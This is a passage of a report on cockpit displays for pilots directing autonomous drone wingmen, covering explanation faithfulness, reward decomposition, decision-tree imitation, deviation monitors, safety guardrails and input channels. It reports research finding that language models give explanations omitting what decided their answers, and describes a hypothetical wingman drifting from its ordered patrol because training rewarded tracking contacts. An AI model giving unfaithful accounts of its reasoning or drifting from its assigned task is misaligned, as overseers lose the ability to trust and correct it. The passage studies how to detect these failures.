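The evidence for these rows is uneven. The two-plan experiment supports showing reasons when the pilot must choose between plans, at least if the plans are often wrong. Wright's first experiment supports showing a short reason when the pilot can't see the cause on the map, and both of her experiments are evidence against adding details that the pilot can't resolve. The case for leaving reasons out during a routine patrol is based on the effort of reading them and on designers' judgement, because none of these experiments measured what a busy pilot loses by not seeing them.

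Showing reasons on request also requires the tablet to have them stored before the pilot asks. If it has to fetch a reason from the wingman, the pilot waits for a round trip over the link and gets no answer if an enemy is jamming the link. The wingman should therefore send a short reason with every change of plan. If the link then drops, the pilot can still look up the reason for the last reported change, such as a turn south.

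## Whether the display tells the truth when a neural network flies the wingman

A wingman can send a reason with each change of plan only if its software stores a plan and a record of why the plan changed. Software that learned to fly by trial and error may store neither. The designer then has to reconstruct them from outside, using methods that are sometimes wrong. A display or explanation is faithful if it reflects what determines the wingman's behaviour.

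### Stored plans and learned policies

A program with written rules stores the patrol order as values in memory: the task, the corners of the area, the next turning point, and the fuel level at which to leave. The program steers by these values, and the display can read them directly instead of keeping its own copy. If the stored turning point is the south-west corner, the wingman will fly there unless something changes the plan.

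A learned policy is usually a neural network, which turns sensor data into manoeuvres by multiplying the data by a large set of numbers, called weights, and adding the results. Developers usually train one for air combat with reinforcement learning. The network tries manoeuvres in a simulator, a formula gives each result a score, called a reward, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring manoeuvres more likely. This process does not require the network to form a plan that a person could read.

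*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021) describes a neural-network agent built for the US military research agency's simulated dogfighting contest. Each of the agent's learned skills receives the position, speed and attitude of both aircraft and sets the ailerons, elevator, rudder and throttle 50 times per simulated second. These networks keep no memory from one step to the next, so there is no stored route to display. A tablet could show the current aileron setting, but that wouldn't help a pilot judge where the aircraft will be in a minute.

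Some learned policies form plans that researchers can detect. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on a small grid. They trained probes, which are very simple classifiers, to predict from the network's internal values which way it would later push a box off each square. These probes did far better than similar probes given only the board. The researchers then changed what the network did by altering its internal values, which is good evidence that it was using the plan to choose its moves.

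That is encouraging for a wingman's display, but Sokoban is an easy case. The whole board is visible, nothing moves except the player and the boxes, and this network has a memory. The researchers also had to guess which concepts to look for, and the plans they decoded often had flaws, such as a missing step. Engineers would have to repeat this work for each new version of a wingman's software, since retraining can change how a network represents its plan.

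### Written rules that choose among learned skills

Many designs combine the two, with written rules choosing the task and a learned skill performing it. The rules are often arranged as a behaviour tree, which *LLM-Driven Self-Refinement for Embodied Drone Task Planning* (2025) describes for drones. The program repeatedly runs through the tree from the top. Some nodes check a condition, such as whether there is enough fuel, and others carry out an action. Each returns "success", "failure" or "running", and the nodes above use these results to select the next action.

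*Agents Play Thousands of 3D Video Games* (2025) replaces some of the action nodes in such a tree with small neural networks. A wingman's rules might tell it to fly home if fuel is below the limit and otherwise to run the patrol skill. The table shows what a display could take from this design, assuming only the patrol skill is learned.

| On the display | Where it comes from | Can the display read it directly? |
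|---|---|---|
| Position and fuel | Sensors | Yes |
| Ordered task and area | Written rules | Yes |
| Which skill is running | Written rules | Yes |
| What will end the task | Written rules | Yes |
| The next turn | The learned skill | No, the software has to predict it |
| The reason for a turn | The learned skill | No, the software has to reconstruct it |

Even the third and fourth rows depend on the selector being a set of written rules. In the agent that Pope and colleagues built, the selector is another neural network. Ten times a second, it picks one of three skills, one for getting behind the opponent and two for shooting with different degrees of caution. A display could truthfully name the active skill, but it would have no rule to show as the reason for the choice, and the name could change faster than a pilot could read it.

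The Air Force has not said which design the YFQ-44A used in October 2026.

### A "patrol" label on a wingman that is following a contact

Suppose the wingman is flying laps of the northern area under orders to report any aircraft it finds. In training, the designers rewarded its patrol skill for covering the area and for keeping contacts on radar, so stretching a lap towards a contact often scored better than turning back on time. When a contact appears to the east, the wingman reports it and continues past its eastern turning point.

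The patrol skill is still active because the rules have not changed anything. It still returns "running", which means only that it has not finished. The tablet therefore reads "Patrolling northern area", which correctly reports the order but not what the wingman is doing. No alert sounds, because the software has not changed mode. After two minutes at 480 knots, the wingman is 16 nautical miles past its turning point.

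The map is still right, since the wingman's position comes from its navigation sensors. But a pilot who has just read "patrolling" may mistake the long eastward leg for a wide turn and take longer to believe the map. Changing the label to "Ordered: patrol" would at least limit it to information the software has. The display needs evidence from the wingman's behaviour to show what the wingman is doing.

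### Running the policy forward

One way to forecast the wingman's path is to run a copy of the policy in a fast simulation. The software gives the network the current positions and speeds of the wingman and the contact, and the network outputs a command. A flight model calculates where the wingman would be a fiftieth of a second later, and the software feeds the new situation back to the network. After 1,500 rounds, the software has a path for the next 30 seconds. In the example, the path would run east beyond the patrol area, and the pilot could see this before the wingman got there.

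This method has the advantage of using the network that actually flies the aircraft, but the rest of the simulation is less reliable because the software has to assume what the contact will do. A straight-line assumption fails for a turning contact just as it does for a turning wingman. A sensible precaution is to run the simulation several times, with the contact going straight, left and right. If the wingman leaves its area in every run, the pilot can take the warning seriously.

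Tiny numerical differences can also make the forecast wrong. Pope and colleagues found that identical networks given identical inputs produced outputs that differed by about a millionth on different types of graphics processor. Over thousands of steps the differences grew, sometimes enough to turn a win into a loss. To deal with this, the team cut off the network's inputs after six decimal places and its commands after two. It would be safer to run the forecast aboard the wingman, on the same type of processor that runs its network, and send the path to the fighter than to run a copy on the pilot's tablet.

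The flight model is never exact either. When DARPA moved its air-combat agents from simulation to the X-62A, an F-16 modified to test such software, the team had no major problems but saw some differences from the simulated results, according to I-Connect007's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight*.

### Splitting the expected reward

A forecast shows where the wingman will go but not why. Reward decomposition tries to supply the reason. Some learned policies work by estimating, for every available action, the total reward that will follow, and then taking the action with the highest estimate. The designer can train a separate estimate for each kind of reward. As *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019) sets out, the parts add up to the total:

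Q(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) + Q₃(s, a)

Here s is the situation, a is an action, Q is the total reward that the software expects, and each numbered Q is the part from one kind of reward. With invented numbers, the wingman's choice at the eastern turning point might look like this:

| Action | Covering the area | Keeping contact on radar | Saving fuel | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn back on time | 6.0 | 1.0 | −1.0 | 6.0 |
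| Keep going east | 4.0 | 4.0 | −1.5 | 6.5 |

The software keeps going east, and the table shows that the reward for keeping the contact on radar made the difference. The tablet could display this as "Following contact to keep it on radar". That message is accurate, because the software chose by comparing these totals, but it doesn't show what in the radar picture produced the 4.0, and the estimate may be wrong.

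Some policies work differently. In Pope and colleagues' agent, one network estimates the reward during training and another flies the aircraft. Splitting the reward estimate into its parts would show what training pushed the flying network towards, but not how that network calculates its actions in flight.

*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes how Saldiran and colleagues applied the method to close air combat to find which reward dominates in each tactical region, such as an offensive or defensive position. Their simulated agent had separate rewards for pointing at the opponent, for getting behind it and for distance. Examining these rewards separately exposed a fault in the agent, which expected different rewards in mirror-image situations where left and right should not matter. In one run the agent slowed down far from its target, mainly to get behind it, although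 its estimate for the distance reward favoured speeding up.

The estimates also varied sharply from moment to moment, so the researchers averaged them over whole regions. A regional average helps an engineer looking for faults, but a pilot wants to know about the current turn. Later work takes a similar approach. *Explaining Strategic Decisions in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Aerial Combat Tactics* (Selmonaj, Antonucci and colleagues, 2025) adapts several explanation techniques to simulated fights between groups of aircraft and presents them as an aid to planning and training. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for assisting Air Traffic Controllers* (2026) combines reward decomposition with flight path analysis and saliency maps, which mark the inputs that most affect a network's output.

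### Training a simpler model to imitate the network

Another approach is to train a decision tree to copy the network. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, such as "Is the contact closer than 20 miles?", whose answers lead to an action. The designer runs the network in simulation, records its action in each situation, and trains the tree to reproduce those actions. The tree's fidelity is the share of new situations in which its action matches the network's.

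Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026), in *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, did this for a network that switches connections in an electricity grid. Their tree picked the network's first choice in 78.3% of test situations and one of its top three choices in 99.9%. In roughly one situation in five, the tree would explain an action the network did not take. A collection of 100 larger trees did worse, matching the network's first choice only 63.3% of the time.

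A tree can also be too big to read. In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026), trees up to 15 questions deep had about 1,800 question nodes for each agent. A pilot would need only the questions that led to the current action, but 15 questions of six words each would take over 20 seconds to read.

High fidelity can mean very little when behaviour is repetitive. *ReShap* (2026), which compares simple imitations of agents that play video games, had to leave out one type of imitation for two games because the recorded agent took the same action every time. A model that always predicted that action would match the agent perfectly and explain nothing. Patrols are repetitive too. If a wingman flies straight in 95% of the records, a tree that always predicts "straight" has 95% fidelity but is wrong whenever the wingman turns. The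 designer should measure fidelity separately for the situations that matter to the pilot, such as the minute after a contact appears.

A European project on collaborative air combat is promoting this technique. EASN's *European Initiative for Collaborative Air Combat Standardization* says that converting networks into decision trees replaces "hidden math" with "auditable rules". An engineer can audit the tree's rules, but while the network flies the aircraft, how well those rules describe the network's decisions depends on the tree's fidelity. The claim is much stronger if the tree itself flies the aircraft, because the display can then show the rules that determine the manoeuvre. Flying with the tree usually reduces performance somewhat, which might be acceptable on a patrol but not in a dogfight.

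### Comparing the flown path with the predicted one

The pilot can learn that something is wrong without any explanation, if the software compares where the wingman is with where it should be. The check divides the gap between the two positions by the error that is normal for such a prediction:

score = gap ÷ expected error

If the score exceeds a threshold, the display alerts the pilot.

How the software predicts the wingman's path matters more than the formula. If the software runs the learned policy forward, the wingman that follows the contact instead of flying its planned laps will still closely match the prediction, because the policy produced both paths. That comparison can reveal a damaged aircraft or a bad flight model, but not a policy that has drifted from its task. To detect that drift, the software has to predict the path from the order, here the planned laps.

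If the wingman normally strays about 0.4 nautical miles to either side of its planned laps and is now 1.2 miles off, its score is 3. The table shows the effect of different thresholds, assuming the software checks four wingmen every 30 seconds and the normal errors follow a bell curve and are independent from one check to the next.

| Threshold | False alarms from four wingmen | Chance that one check misses a wingman truly 1.2 miles off |
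|---|---|---|
| 2 | About 22 an hour | 16% |
| 3 | About 1.3 an hour | 50% |
| 4 | About one in 33 hours | 84% |

The lowest threshold would give the pilot a false alarm every three minutes, which no one would tolerate for long. The highest does poorly in the right-hand column, which assumes the wingman stays 1.2 miles off. A wingman that is really leaving, flying directly away from its path, is more than five miles off at the next check, with a score of 13. On a patrol, a threshold of 4 therefore delays the warning by about half a minute but gives very few false alarms. Near the fighter, half a minute is far too long, so a lower threshold makes sense.

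Slow drift is harder to detect. A wingman that strays only half a mile towards a contact scores 1.25, well below any of these thresholds. The software can make the drift easier to detect by averaging the gap over several checks, because normal errors tend to cancel while the drift remains. Over nine checks, the expected error of the average falls to a third, about 0.13 miles, and the half-mile drift scores 3.75. Real errors cancel less than this calculation assumes, since a steady wind pushes the aircraft the same way at every check, so designers would need to set the expected error from recorded flights.

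The software must also compare positions for the same moment, because an old report alone can produce a gap of a mile or more. Running the check aboard the wingman avoids most of this problem, but the fighter should also run its own check in case the link or the wingman's software fails.

An alert from this check might read "Off patrol path, 5 miles east". It doesn't explain why the wingman left the path, but it is based on a measured position and a stored order, so it is faithful regardless of what happens inside the network. The check would miss a wingman that flew the path perfectly with its radar pointing the wrong way. Catching that error would require a similar check on the radar.

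### Explanations written by a language model

A language model could turn all this into a fluent sentence, such as "Extending the eastern leg to identify a contact." That sentence could explain either another program's behavior or the model's own.

*Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a method that trains a decision tree to imitate the agent, then has a language model explain the agent's behaviour from the tree. The explanation can't be more faithful to the agent than the tree is. If the tree matches the network's action 78% of the time and the language model reports the tree correctly 95% of the time, only about 74% of the sentences correctly describe a tree that agreed with the network. Even that figure overstates faithfulness, because the tree can pick the same action as the network for a different reason. Faithful and unfaithful sentences read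 equally well, so the pilot can't tell which ones to doubt.

The second case arises when a language model interprets the pilot's order and then explains its choice. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues tested such explanations by giving models multiple-choice questions after worked examples in which the right answer was always A. The models chose A more often as a result. Their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern and instead gave plausible arguments for the wrong answer.

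Models that write out long reasoning before they answer are somewhat better at reporting what influenced the answer, but still not good at it. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), a paper from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested this by adding hints about the answer to questions and picking out the cases where the hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in about 25% of those cases, and DeepSeek's R1 in about 39%. Both models date from early 2025, so the percentages may not hold for current ones, but the result shows that detailed reasoning can leave out what decided the answer.

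Designers can run the same kind of test on a cockpit system. Suppose the model picks the planned box for "northern area" and explains that the box fits the mission plan. The designer then swaps the order of the two areas in the model's input and changes nothing else. If the model now picks the airspace north of the fighter, the order of the list determined the choice, and the explanation was wrong. A few hundred such swaps before a software release would show how often this happens. A restatement that only fills in a fixed sentence avoids the problem because it gives no reason for the choice.

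### What has flown, and what pilots have judged

Learned policies have flown real fighters. According to Edwards Air Force Base, the X-62A made 21 test flights in a programme that led to dogfights against a crewed F-16, in which the two aircraft came as close as 2,000 feet. A safety pilot sat aboard, ready to take over. Earlier, in simulation, an agent developed by Pope and colleagues had beaten a graduate of the Air Force's F-16 weapons instructor course five times out of five.

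These results concern how well the software fights. The explanation methods have been tested much less. Selmonaj and colleagues worked with simulated combat, as did Saldiran and colleagues, and the imitation trees described above copied networks for power grids, simulated agents and video games. Former pilots and officers watched recordings of Pope and colleagues' agent and helped adjust its rewards, but they were judging its tactics, not a display. Defence Connect reports that the US Air Force Test Pilot School used simulators to gauge pilots' trust in the air-combat agents and how well pilot and agent were aligned. Trust is worth measuring, but a pilot can trust an agent without being able to tell what it will do next.

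### Whether predictable limits matter more than explanations

Some engineers would rather work on limiting what the wingman can do than on explaining its decisions. They argue that a pilot doesn't need to know how an autopilot calculates its commands, as long as it behaves predictably within known limits. If the wingman can't leave its area, can't come within a mile of the fighter and can't fire without permission, the pilot can plan around it without knowing why it turned left. Such limits are also easier to test. An engineer can try to make the aircraft break a limit, but it is much harder to establish that a stated reason was the real one.

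Separate software can enforce limits on a learned policy by checking each command and changing any that would take the aircraft past a limit. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports tests of such a system on the X-62A in September 2024. The system passed all 14 test points, including some in which the pilot deliberately tried to break the limits. A human was flying, so the tests don't show how the system handles a neural network's commands. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) applied a safety filter of this kind to a learned controller flying towards another aircraft, but only in a simulation of the X-62A.

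Limits on what the wingman may do still leave a lot of room for unwanted behaviour. A boundary around the northern area would stop the wingman from chasing a contact out of it, but not from following one around in one corner of the area and leaving the rest unwatched. A tighter boundary would rule out manoeuvres that the patrol needs.

The limits are also known only for conditions that somebody has tested. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), written by a test pilot, points out that the X-62A's flights don't include real sensors, jamming and other contested conditions, uncooperative opponents or any mission other than air-to-air combat. A pilot who has learned to predict a wingman in training may find that it behaves differently when its radar picture is poor. Explanations can help find such problems before anyone flies, as they did when the split rewards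 exposed an agent that treated left and right differently.

Automation that enforces a limit can surprise the pilot. *Explainable Interface for Human-Autonomy Teaming* notes that automation which overrides a dangerous action can provoke unexpected responses from operators who don't know the system well. A wingman that suddenly turns back at an invisible boundary could provoke such a response from a fighter pilot flying beside it.

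Present evidence seems to favor limits in the cockpit and explanations on the ground, where an engineer has time to doubt them. The tablet can provide both when the safety software overrides the network, because the software does so for a written reason. The tablet can draw the boundary in advance and then truthfully report "Turned back at edge of area".

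## Screens, helmets, speech and sound in the cockpit

A pilot watching an enemy aircraft over one shoulder may leave the message "Turned back at edge of area" unread on a tablet for a minute. A voice in the headset could deliver it at once, unless somebody is already talking on the radio.

### What each channel can carry

The times in the table are rough estimates for a practised pilot, not measurements.

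| Channel | What it suits | Eyes away from the outside view | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tablet | Drawing an area, comparing plans | 1 to 2 seconds to read, 5 or more to enter an order | Hard to tap in a tight turn; sunlight washes it out |
| Wide built-in screen | A map of every aircraft, with its task and condition | 1 to 2 seconds to read, 3 or more to enter an order | The far corners are hard to reach in a turn |
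| Helmet display | The direction of a wingman, a few words | Almost none, but symbols can cover what is behind them | Bright cloud hides symbols; sight fades in hard turns |
| Speech | Short orders, restatements and questions | None | Radio calls, noise and strained breathing |
| Directional sound | Where to look | None | Noise; front and back are easy to confuse |
| Vibration | That something is wrong, and roughly on which side | None | Buffeting and the pressure of the seat can mask it |

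A few seconds matter because fighters fly so fast. If two fly towards each other, each at 250 metres a second, they get three kilometres closer in the six seconds a pilot might spend entering an order.

Hard turns make it harder for a pilot to tap, speak and see. At 6 g, six times normal gravity, an arm that weighs 4 kg feels like 24 kg, so tapping a small button is slow and inaccurate. The pilot also tenses the legs and stomach and breathes in short bursts to keep blood in the brain, which makes it hard to speak a full order. Sight usually narrows from the edges, so a symbol at the edge of the visor may be the first thing to disappear. Sight also usually fades before hearing, so a tone can reach a pilot who briefly can't read anything.

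### Why the first flights used tablets

Software on a tablet is much easier to change than a fighter's own software. The fighter's operational flight program controls its avionics and connects them to its weapons, so engineers have to test any change to it thoroughly. If the software on a separate tablet crashes, the pilot can no longer see the wingman's reports but can still fly and fight. Developers can also install a new version between flights.

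Staff at the defence company Raytheon gave this reason to TWZ in 2022, when one of their test pilots was directing four drones by tablet. Steve Fino, a former F-15C pilot who led the company's work on autonomy, acknowledged that pilots don't want another thing to look at in the cockpit. In one laboratory task, people took almost twice as long to find targets when they had to monitor two displays instead of one.

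Lockheed Martin also saw the tablet as a starting point. John Clark, then head of its Skunk Works division, told TWZ and other reporters in September 2024 that a touch interface might be the quickest way to begin experiments but "may not be the end state".

Fighter pilots were still using tablets in 2026. SlashGear's *Unmanned Fighter Plays Wingman For F-22 Raptor Pilots In US Air Force* reports that the F-22 flight of February 2026 replaced the tablet with the Bashi interface and software running on the fighter. But Bashi was also on a tablet, so the pilot still had to look down, though the software may have moved into the fighter.

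### What the makers say about using one in a fight

Mike Atwood, who runs advanced aircraft programmes at General Atomics, made the bluntest criticism in a 2024 podcast quoted in TWZ's *Construction Of First Collaborative Combat Aircraft Drone Has Begun At General Atomics*. He had flown in a jet with a tablet, and said "it was really hard to fly the airplane", let alone operate its weapons and think about where a second aircraft was and what it would do next. He said the simple version of the system, with training, "didn't work".

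Atwood criticised the kind of control as well as the device. The early tablets gave pilots what he called discrete control, in which they direct the drone's individual actions. A larger or better-placed screen would not remove that work, but task-based guidance would remove much of it. He wants to go further and have the wingman sense what the pilot is trying to do, such as attack or withdraw, and support the fighter without an order, so that the pilot needn't think about the wingman's fuel, weapons or height.

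General Atomics sells autonomous aircraft, so it has a commercial interest in concluding that they need more autonomy. The proposal also makes misunderstandings harder to catch. A pilot can compare a restatement with the order they gave, but if the wingman has inferred the order from the fighter's movements, the pilot may not know there is anything to check. A display would have to show the inference, for example "Supporting your withdrawal", and the pilot would then have to do some of the reading that Atwood hoped to avoid.

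Lockheed Martin's public claims are more optimistic. When the company announced the Nevada flight of 2025, O.J. Sanchez of Skunk Works described its "simple and intuitive interfaces" for single-seat aircraft, but the company gave no measurements to support this. Lockheed Martin (2024) describes earlier flights in which a "battle manager" in an L-39 jet used a touchscreen to assign targets to two AI-controlled jets, which then defeated two mock enemies. The L-39 has two seats, and a photograph of one such test shows the touchscreen in the back, where a person can leave the flying to someone else. The F-22 has only one seat, so its pilot would have to fly the aircraft as well.

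### Touch, voice and both together

The most relevant comparison of input methods is *Effects of Touch, Voice, and Multimodal Input, and Task Load on Multiple-UAV* (Levulis, DeLucia and Kim, 2018), which used a simulated helicopter mission. Participants supervised two Black Hawk helicopters and three drones on the way to a landing zone. They also classified the drones' photographs, responded to instrument warnings and answered radio calls. They used touch, voice or both.

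Participants performed better on every task with touch, or with touch and voice combined, than with voice alone. They also reported less workload and better situation awareness. In the earlier report by Levulis, Kim and DeLucia (2016), *Effects of Touch, Voice, and Multimodal Input on Multiple-UAV Monitoring During Simulated*, eighteen people used each method for 8.5 minutes. With touch or the combination, they classified more photographs, classified them faster and answered more radio questions correctly than with voice, but the combination was not significantly better than touch alone.

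Having to answer radio calls probably explains much of why voice commands did poorly. A person can't speak a command and answer a call at the same time, and Levulis and colleagues advise caution where users share communication channels. Fighter pilots have the same conflict, and they also have to fly, which the participants did not. Flying would make touch harder too, so touch might lose some or all of its advantage in a fighter, though the experiment can't show how much.

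Two experiments in the IMPACT project let operators choose between mouse, touch and speech to call plays. The operators had experience flying drones or defending military bases.

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Operators in the results | 6 | 8 |
| Vehicles to direct | 6 | 12 |
| Use of touch | One operator, who completed no play correctly | None of the 388 plays |
| Use of speech | Two operators | 3 of the 388 plays |
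| Word error rate for valid spoken commands | 22% | 23% |

The mouse clearly outperformed the alternatives, partly because they worked badly. In the first experiment, operators sometimes had to touch an icon three times before it responded. The icons were 6.35 mm across, while the US military design standard recommends a touch area 15.2 mm square. For the second experiment, the designers enlarged the icons only to 7.94 mm and fitted a larger touchscreen that required a longer reach. When plays in the first experiment went correctly, the average times for mouse and speech differed by only 2.5 seconds.

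At a word error rate of 23%, about three in four five-word commands would contain an error, if the errors were independent. A small vocabulary is not enough by itself to make speech recognition reliable, since the first IMPACT experiment used just 84 words. The speech recogniser in Dudek's simulator did far better, even in noise. Fino told TWZ that voice control is "not a very challenging problem" because pilots use a limited vocabulary from a tactics manual, but he expected trouble when an excited pilot departs from the standard wording. A test with calm speakers at a desk would not reveal this problem.

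Speech also caused a problem that better recognition would not fix. In the second IMPACT experiment, two operators called plays by voice but forgot to confirm them straight away, leaving the windows open while they called other plays. The delayed plays took 14 minutes on average to complete. A cockpit needs to keep an unconfirmed order visible, because a pilot who forgets a spoken prompt has nothing to look back at.

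The same operators mostly chose speech to ask the system questions, such as which vehicle could reach a place fastest. They accepted the poor speech recognition because asking was quicker than searching the screens. A pilot who wants to know why the wingman has turned south is in a similar position, and a misheard question does less harm than a misheard order.

Speech may also work better as an addition to hand controls than as a replacement. *Multimodal control of sensors on multiple simulated unmanned vehicles* describes experiments in which novices controlled the sensors of up to five vehicles. Adding speech to a gamepad improved their responses to warnings, which suggests that speech left them more attention to spare. A gamepad is more like a fighter's stick and throttle than a tablet is, because its buttons are under the fingers.

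### A wide screen for the Typhoon

BAE Systems is working out how a pilot could direct CCAs on the wide-area display planned for the Eurofighter Typhoon, according to Aviation Week's *BAE Systems Exploring Typhoon And CCA Control Concepts*. This is still a concept, so the case for it rests on design arguments.

The main advantage of using the fighter's built-in screen is that one map can show the wingman's route, its patrol area and the threats the fighter's sensors have found. With a separate tablet, the pilot may have to compare two maps at different scales, or may find that a missile site appears on only one of them. A larger screen also has room for bigger buttons and for a wingman panel that doesn't cover the targets.

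However, the second IMPACT experiment suggests that size doesn't solve the problem of reach. A thumb-operated cursor on the throttle would keep both of the pilot's hands on the controls, and it is the closest thing in a fighter to the mouse that the IMPACT operators preferred, but pilots' thumbs are already busy. *What it might be like for Air Force fighter pilots to command* (Roza, 2022) cites a description of the F-16's stick as offering about sixteen thumb-operated choices.

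Roza tried a cockpit demonstrator that Collins Aerospace showed at a conference in 2022. It had large touchscreens and six simulated wingmen. When one wingman lost a sensor, Britt Hurst, a former F-15C pilot working for Collins, used the touchscreen to make it loiter and to reassign its jamming task to another. Hurst said that pilots could rearrange the screens to suit themselves. That may help a pilot who has arranged them carefully, but it could slow one who looks for the fuel figure where it was on the previous flight.

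Hurst's old F-15C, which he considered outdated, had around 200 switches, buttons and knobs. A pilot can find a knob by feel while looking outside. Finding a button on a touchscreen takes a glance, and in a fight the pilot may need a second glance to check that the tap worked. A few physical controls for the most urgent orders, such as "abort", would avoid both glances.

### Project Intuity and the helmet

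A helmet display projects symbols onto the visor, so the pilot can read them while looking outside. BAE unveiled a prototype helmet called Project Intuity at the Farnborough Airshow in July 2026. The company says it is meant to help pilots command fleets of drones. Military Times reports that the helmet combines head tracking with directional sound, and that BAE could add eye tracking later.

| BAE's claim | What it leaves open |
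|---|---|
| Twice the display area of current helmets | If the shape is the same, the picture is about 41% wider and taller |
| "Quad high-definition resolution" | How readable the symbols are against sunlit cloud |
| Lighter than other models | The weight, which BAE has not given |
| Will help pilots command drone fleets | How quickly and accurately pilots can do so |

BAE has not tied the prototype to an aircraft programme or set a date for service. The company says more than 1,000 of its helmet displays are in use in ten countries. Weight matters because the pilot's neck has to support the helmet in turns, and at 9 g a saving of 200 grams reduces the load on the neck by 1.8 kg.

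Head tracking lets the visor mark the wingman's place in the sky, even when it is too far away to see. The mark can mislead if the wingman's last report is old. If the wingman has since moved 2 km across the pilot's view, the mark is off by about 6 degrees at a range of 20 km and about 22 degrees at 5 km. A mark drawn on the real sky looks exact, so the hollow symbol for a predicted position is needed at least as much on the visor as on the map.

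A visor is poorly suited to showing a map of the patrol area, because a map large enough to read would cover part of the sky. The visor could show a pointer to the area instead. In the example where the software picks the planned box rather than the airspace to the north, the pointer would be about 63 degrees to the left of where the pilot expects it, so the pilot would notice the mistake quickly. The pointer would not reveal the mistake if the two areas lay in the same direction at different distances.

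### Directional sound and vibration

Directional sound makes a tone or voice seem to come from a particular place. The headset plays the sound slightly earlier and louder in the ear nearer to that place, and filters it to imitate the effect of the outer ear. Software has to track which way the pilot's head is pointing, or the sound will seem to move with the head when the pilot turns to look.

Its advantage is that the pilot doesn't have to convert a compass direction into left or right. "Contact north-east" is useful only to a pilot who knows the fighter's heading, which changes constantly in a fight. A sound from the right already gives the direction relative to the pilot's body. However, people often confuse sounds in front with sounds behind, and cockpit noise can mask the details that distinguish them.

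The US Army has considered similar cues for crews that command robotic ground vehicles. Perelman, Lakhmani and Wright (2020), in *Human-Autonomy Teaming Essential Research Program Project 2*, describe a planned system of sounds and vibrations, and another that would turn laser measurements of the surroundings into vibration. They argue that spoken reports congest the radio and that watching screens puts the whole burden on sight. Their target was to improve crews' understanding of the vehicles by at least 25%. Unlike a ground crew, a pilot may have to hear or feel the cues during a 6 g turn.

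The Collins demonstrator used seat vibration to warn of missiles. Roza reports that if a missile system targeted the fighter from the right, the right side of the seat would vibrate and signals would appear on the main panel and the head-up display. Giving the warning in several places makes the pilot less likely to miss it. The pilot would still need the displays to identify the threat, since the seat can convey little more than which side it is on and how urgent it is. The demonstration took place in a showroom, without the buffeting of a real aircraft, which could mask the vibration.

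In a small preliminary experiment with simulated drones, continuous vibration seemed better for monitoring how well a drone kept to its course, while vibration triggered at a set threshold seemed better for signalling a single event, such as a late arrival. Continuous vibration could therefore suit a wingman that is drifting off its patrol path, but with four wingmen the pilot would have trouble telling which one was drifting. The experiment did not compare vibration with sound.

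### Dividing the messages among them

| Message | Main channel | Supporting channel |
|---|---|---|
| Summary of state | Built-in screen, or a tablet until one is available | Visor symbol for one wingman the pilot selects |
| Confirmation of an order | Map, with a spoken restatement if a mistake would be serious | Pointer in the visor to the area or target |
| Urgent warning about a wingman | Directional tone and a few spoken words | The same words in the visor until the pilot dismisses them |

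A summary of the wingman's state belongs on a screen because the pilot can wait to look at it until there is time. The tests of coloured icons described earlier support showing it visually, although the participants sat at desks. The evidence for preferring a built-in screen to a tablet is weaker, mainly the makers' own complaints about tablets and the general effort of watching another display.

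The evidence on spoken confirmations is mixed. Dudek's comparison of spoken and on-screen questions supports using speech for important orders. The helicopter experiment suggests that speech can clash with the radio, though it tested people giving voice commands, not listening to a computer. A reasonable compromise is for the software to show the restatement on the map immediately and wait for a gap in the radio traffic before speaking. The wait matters little for an attack order, since the wingman should be holding for approval anyway. For a patrol order, a wingman that has already set off may be far along its route before the pilot hears where it is going.

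Urgent warnings need more than one channel because any single channel can fail. A pilot can hear a tone when a hard turn dims their sight, and can still read text in the visor after a radio call drowns out a spoken warning. This follows from how the senses and the equipment work, but there is much less evidence on how well a pilot would respond to this combination.

The designer also has to decide what the tone's direction means. The tone could point to the wingman or to whatever is threatening it, and a pilot who guesses wrong will search the wrong part of the sky. If the wingman is about to collide with the fighter, the tone should come from the wingman's direction. If the wingman's radar has failed, direction adds nothing, and an ordinary tone with the spoken words "Two, radar failed" is clearer.

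Vibration is missing from the table because it is safer to keep it for threats to the fighter itself. A pilot who has learned that a buzz on the right means a missile may turn hard before reading anything, which would be unnecessary if the buzz only meant that a wingman's radar was weak.

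## Testing whether pilots know what the wingman is doing

Pilots' opinions of a display are a poor test of whether they know what the wingman is doing. Designers usually ask pilots whether they like a new display, but a pilot who never noticed the wingman flying to the wrong northern area will think the mission went smoothly and rate the display highly. Asking pilots how aware they felt has the same weakness, because they can't report what they missed.

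To learn whether pilots know the wingman's state and task, a tester has to compare what they believe with what is true. Pilots' opinions of the display are still useful for finding a confusing label or a panel that covers a target.

### Questions during a simulation

One way to test pilots is to stop the simulation without warning, blank the screens and ask questions such as "Which area is the wingman patrolling?" and "When will it leave?" Researchers check the answers against the simulator's records, so the score doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. This method, developed by Endsley, can cover all three levels of situation awareness, but it relies heavily on memory. A pilot who has forgotten the fuel figure but could find it on the screen in half a second loses a mark, even though forgetting it hardly matters in flight.

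The tester can instead ask questions while the simulation runs and the screens are on, and time the answers. A quick, correct answer suggests that the pilot already knew or knew where to look. However, answering takes attention away from the mission.

Both methods also draw the pilot's attention to what the wingman is doing. A pilot who has just had to say where the wingman is patrolling will probably check the area after the next order too. A tester who wants to know whether pilots notice a misread order without prompting should ask the questions in separate runs.

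### Timing a look at the right drone

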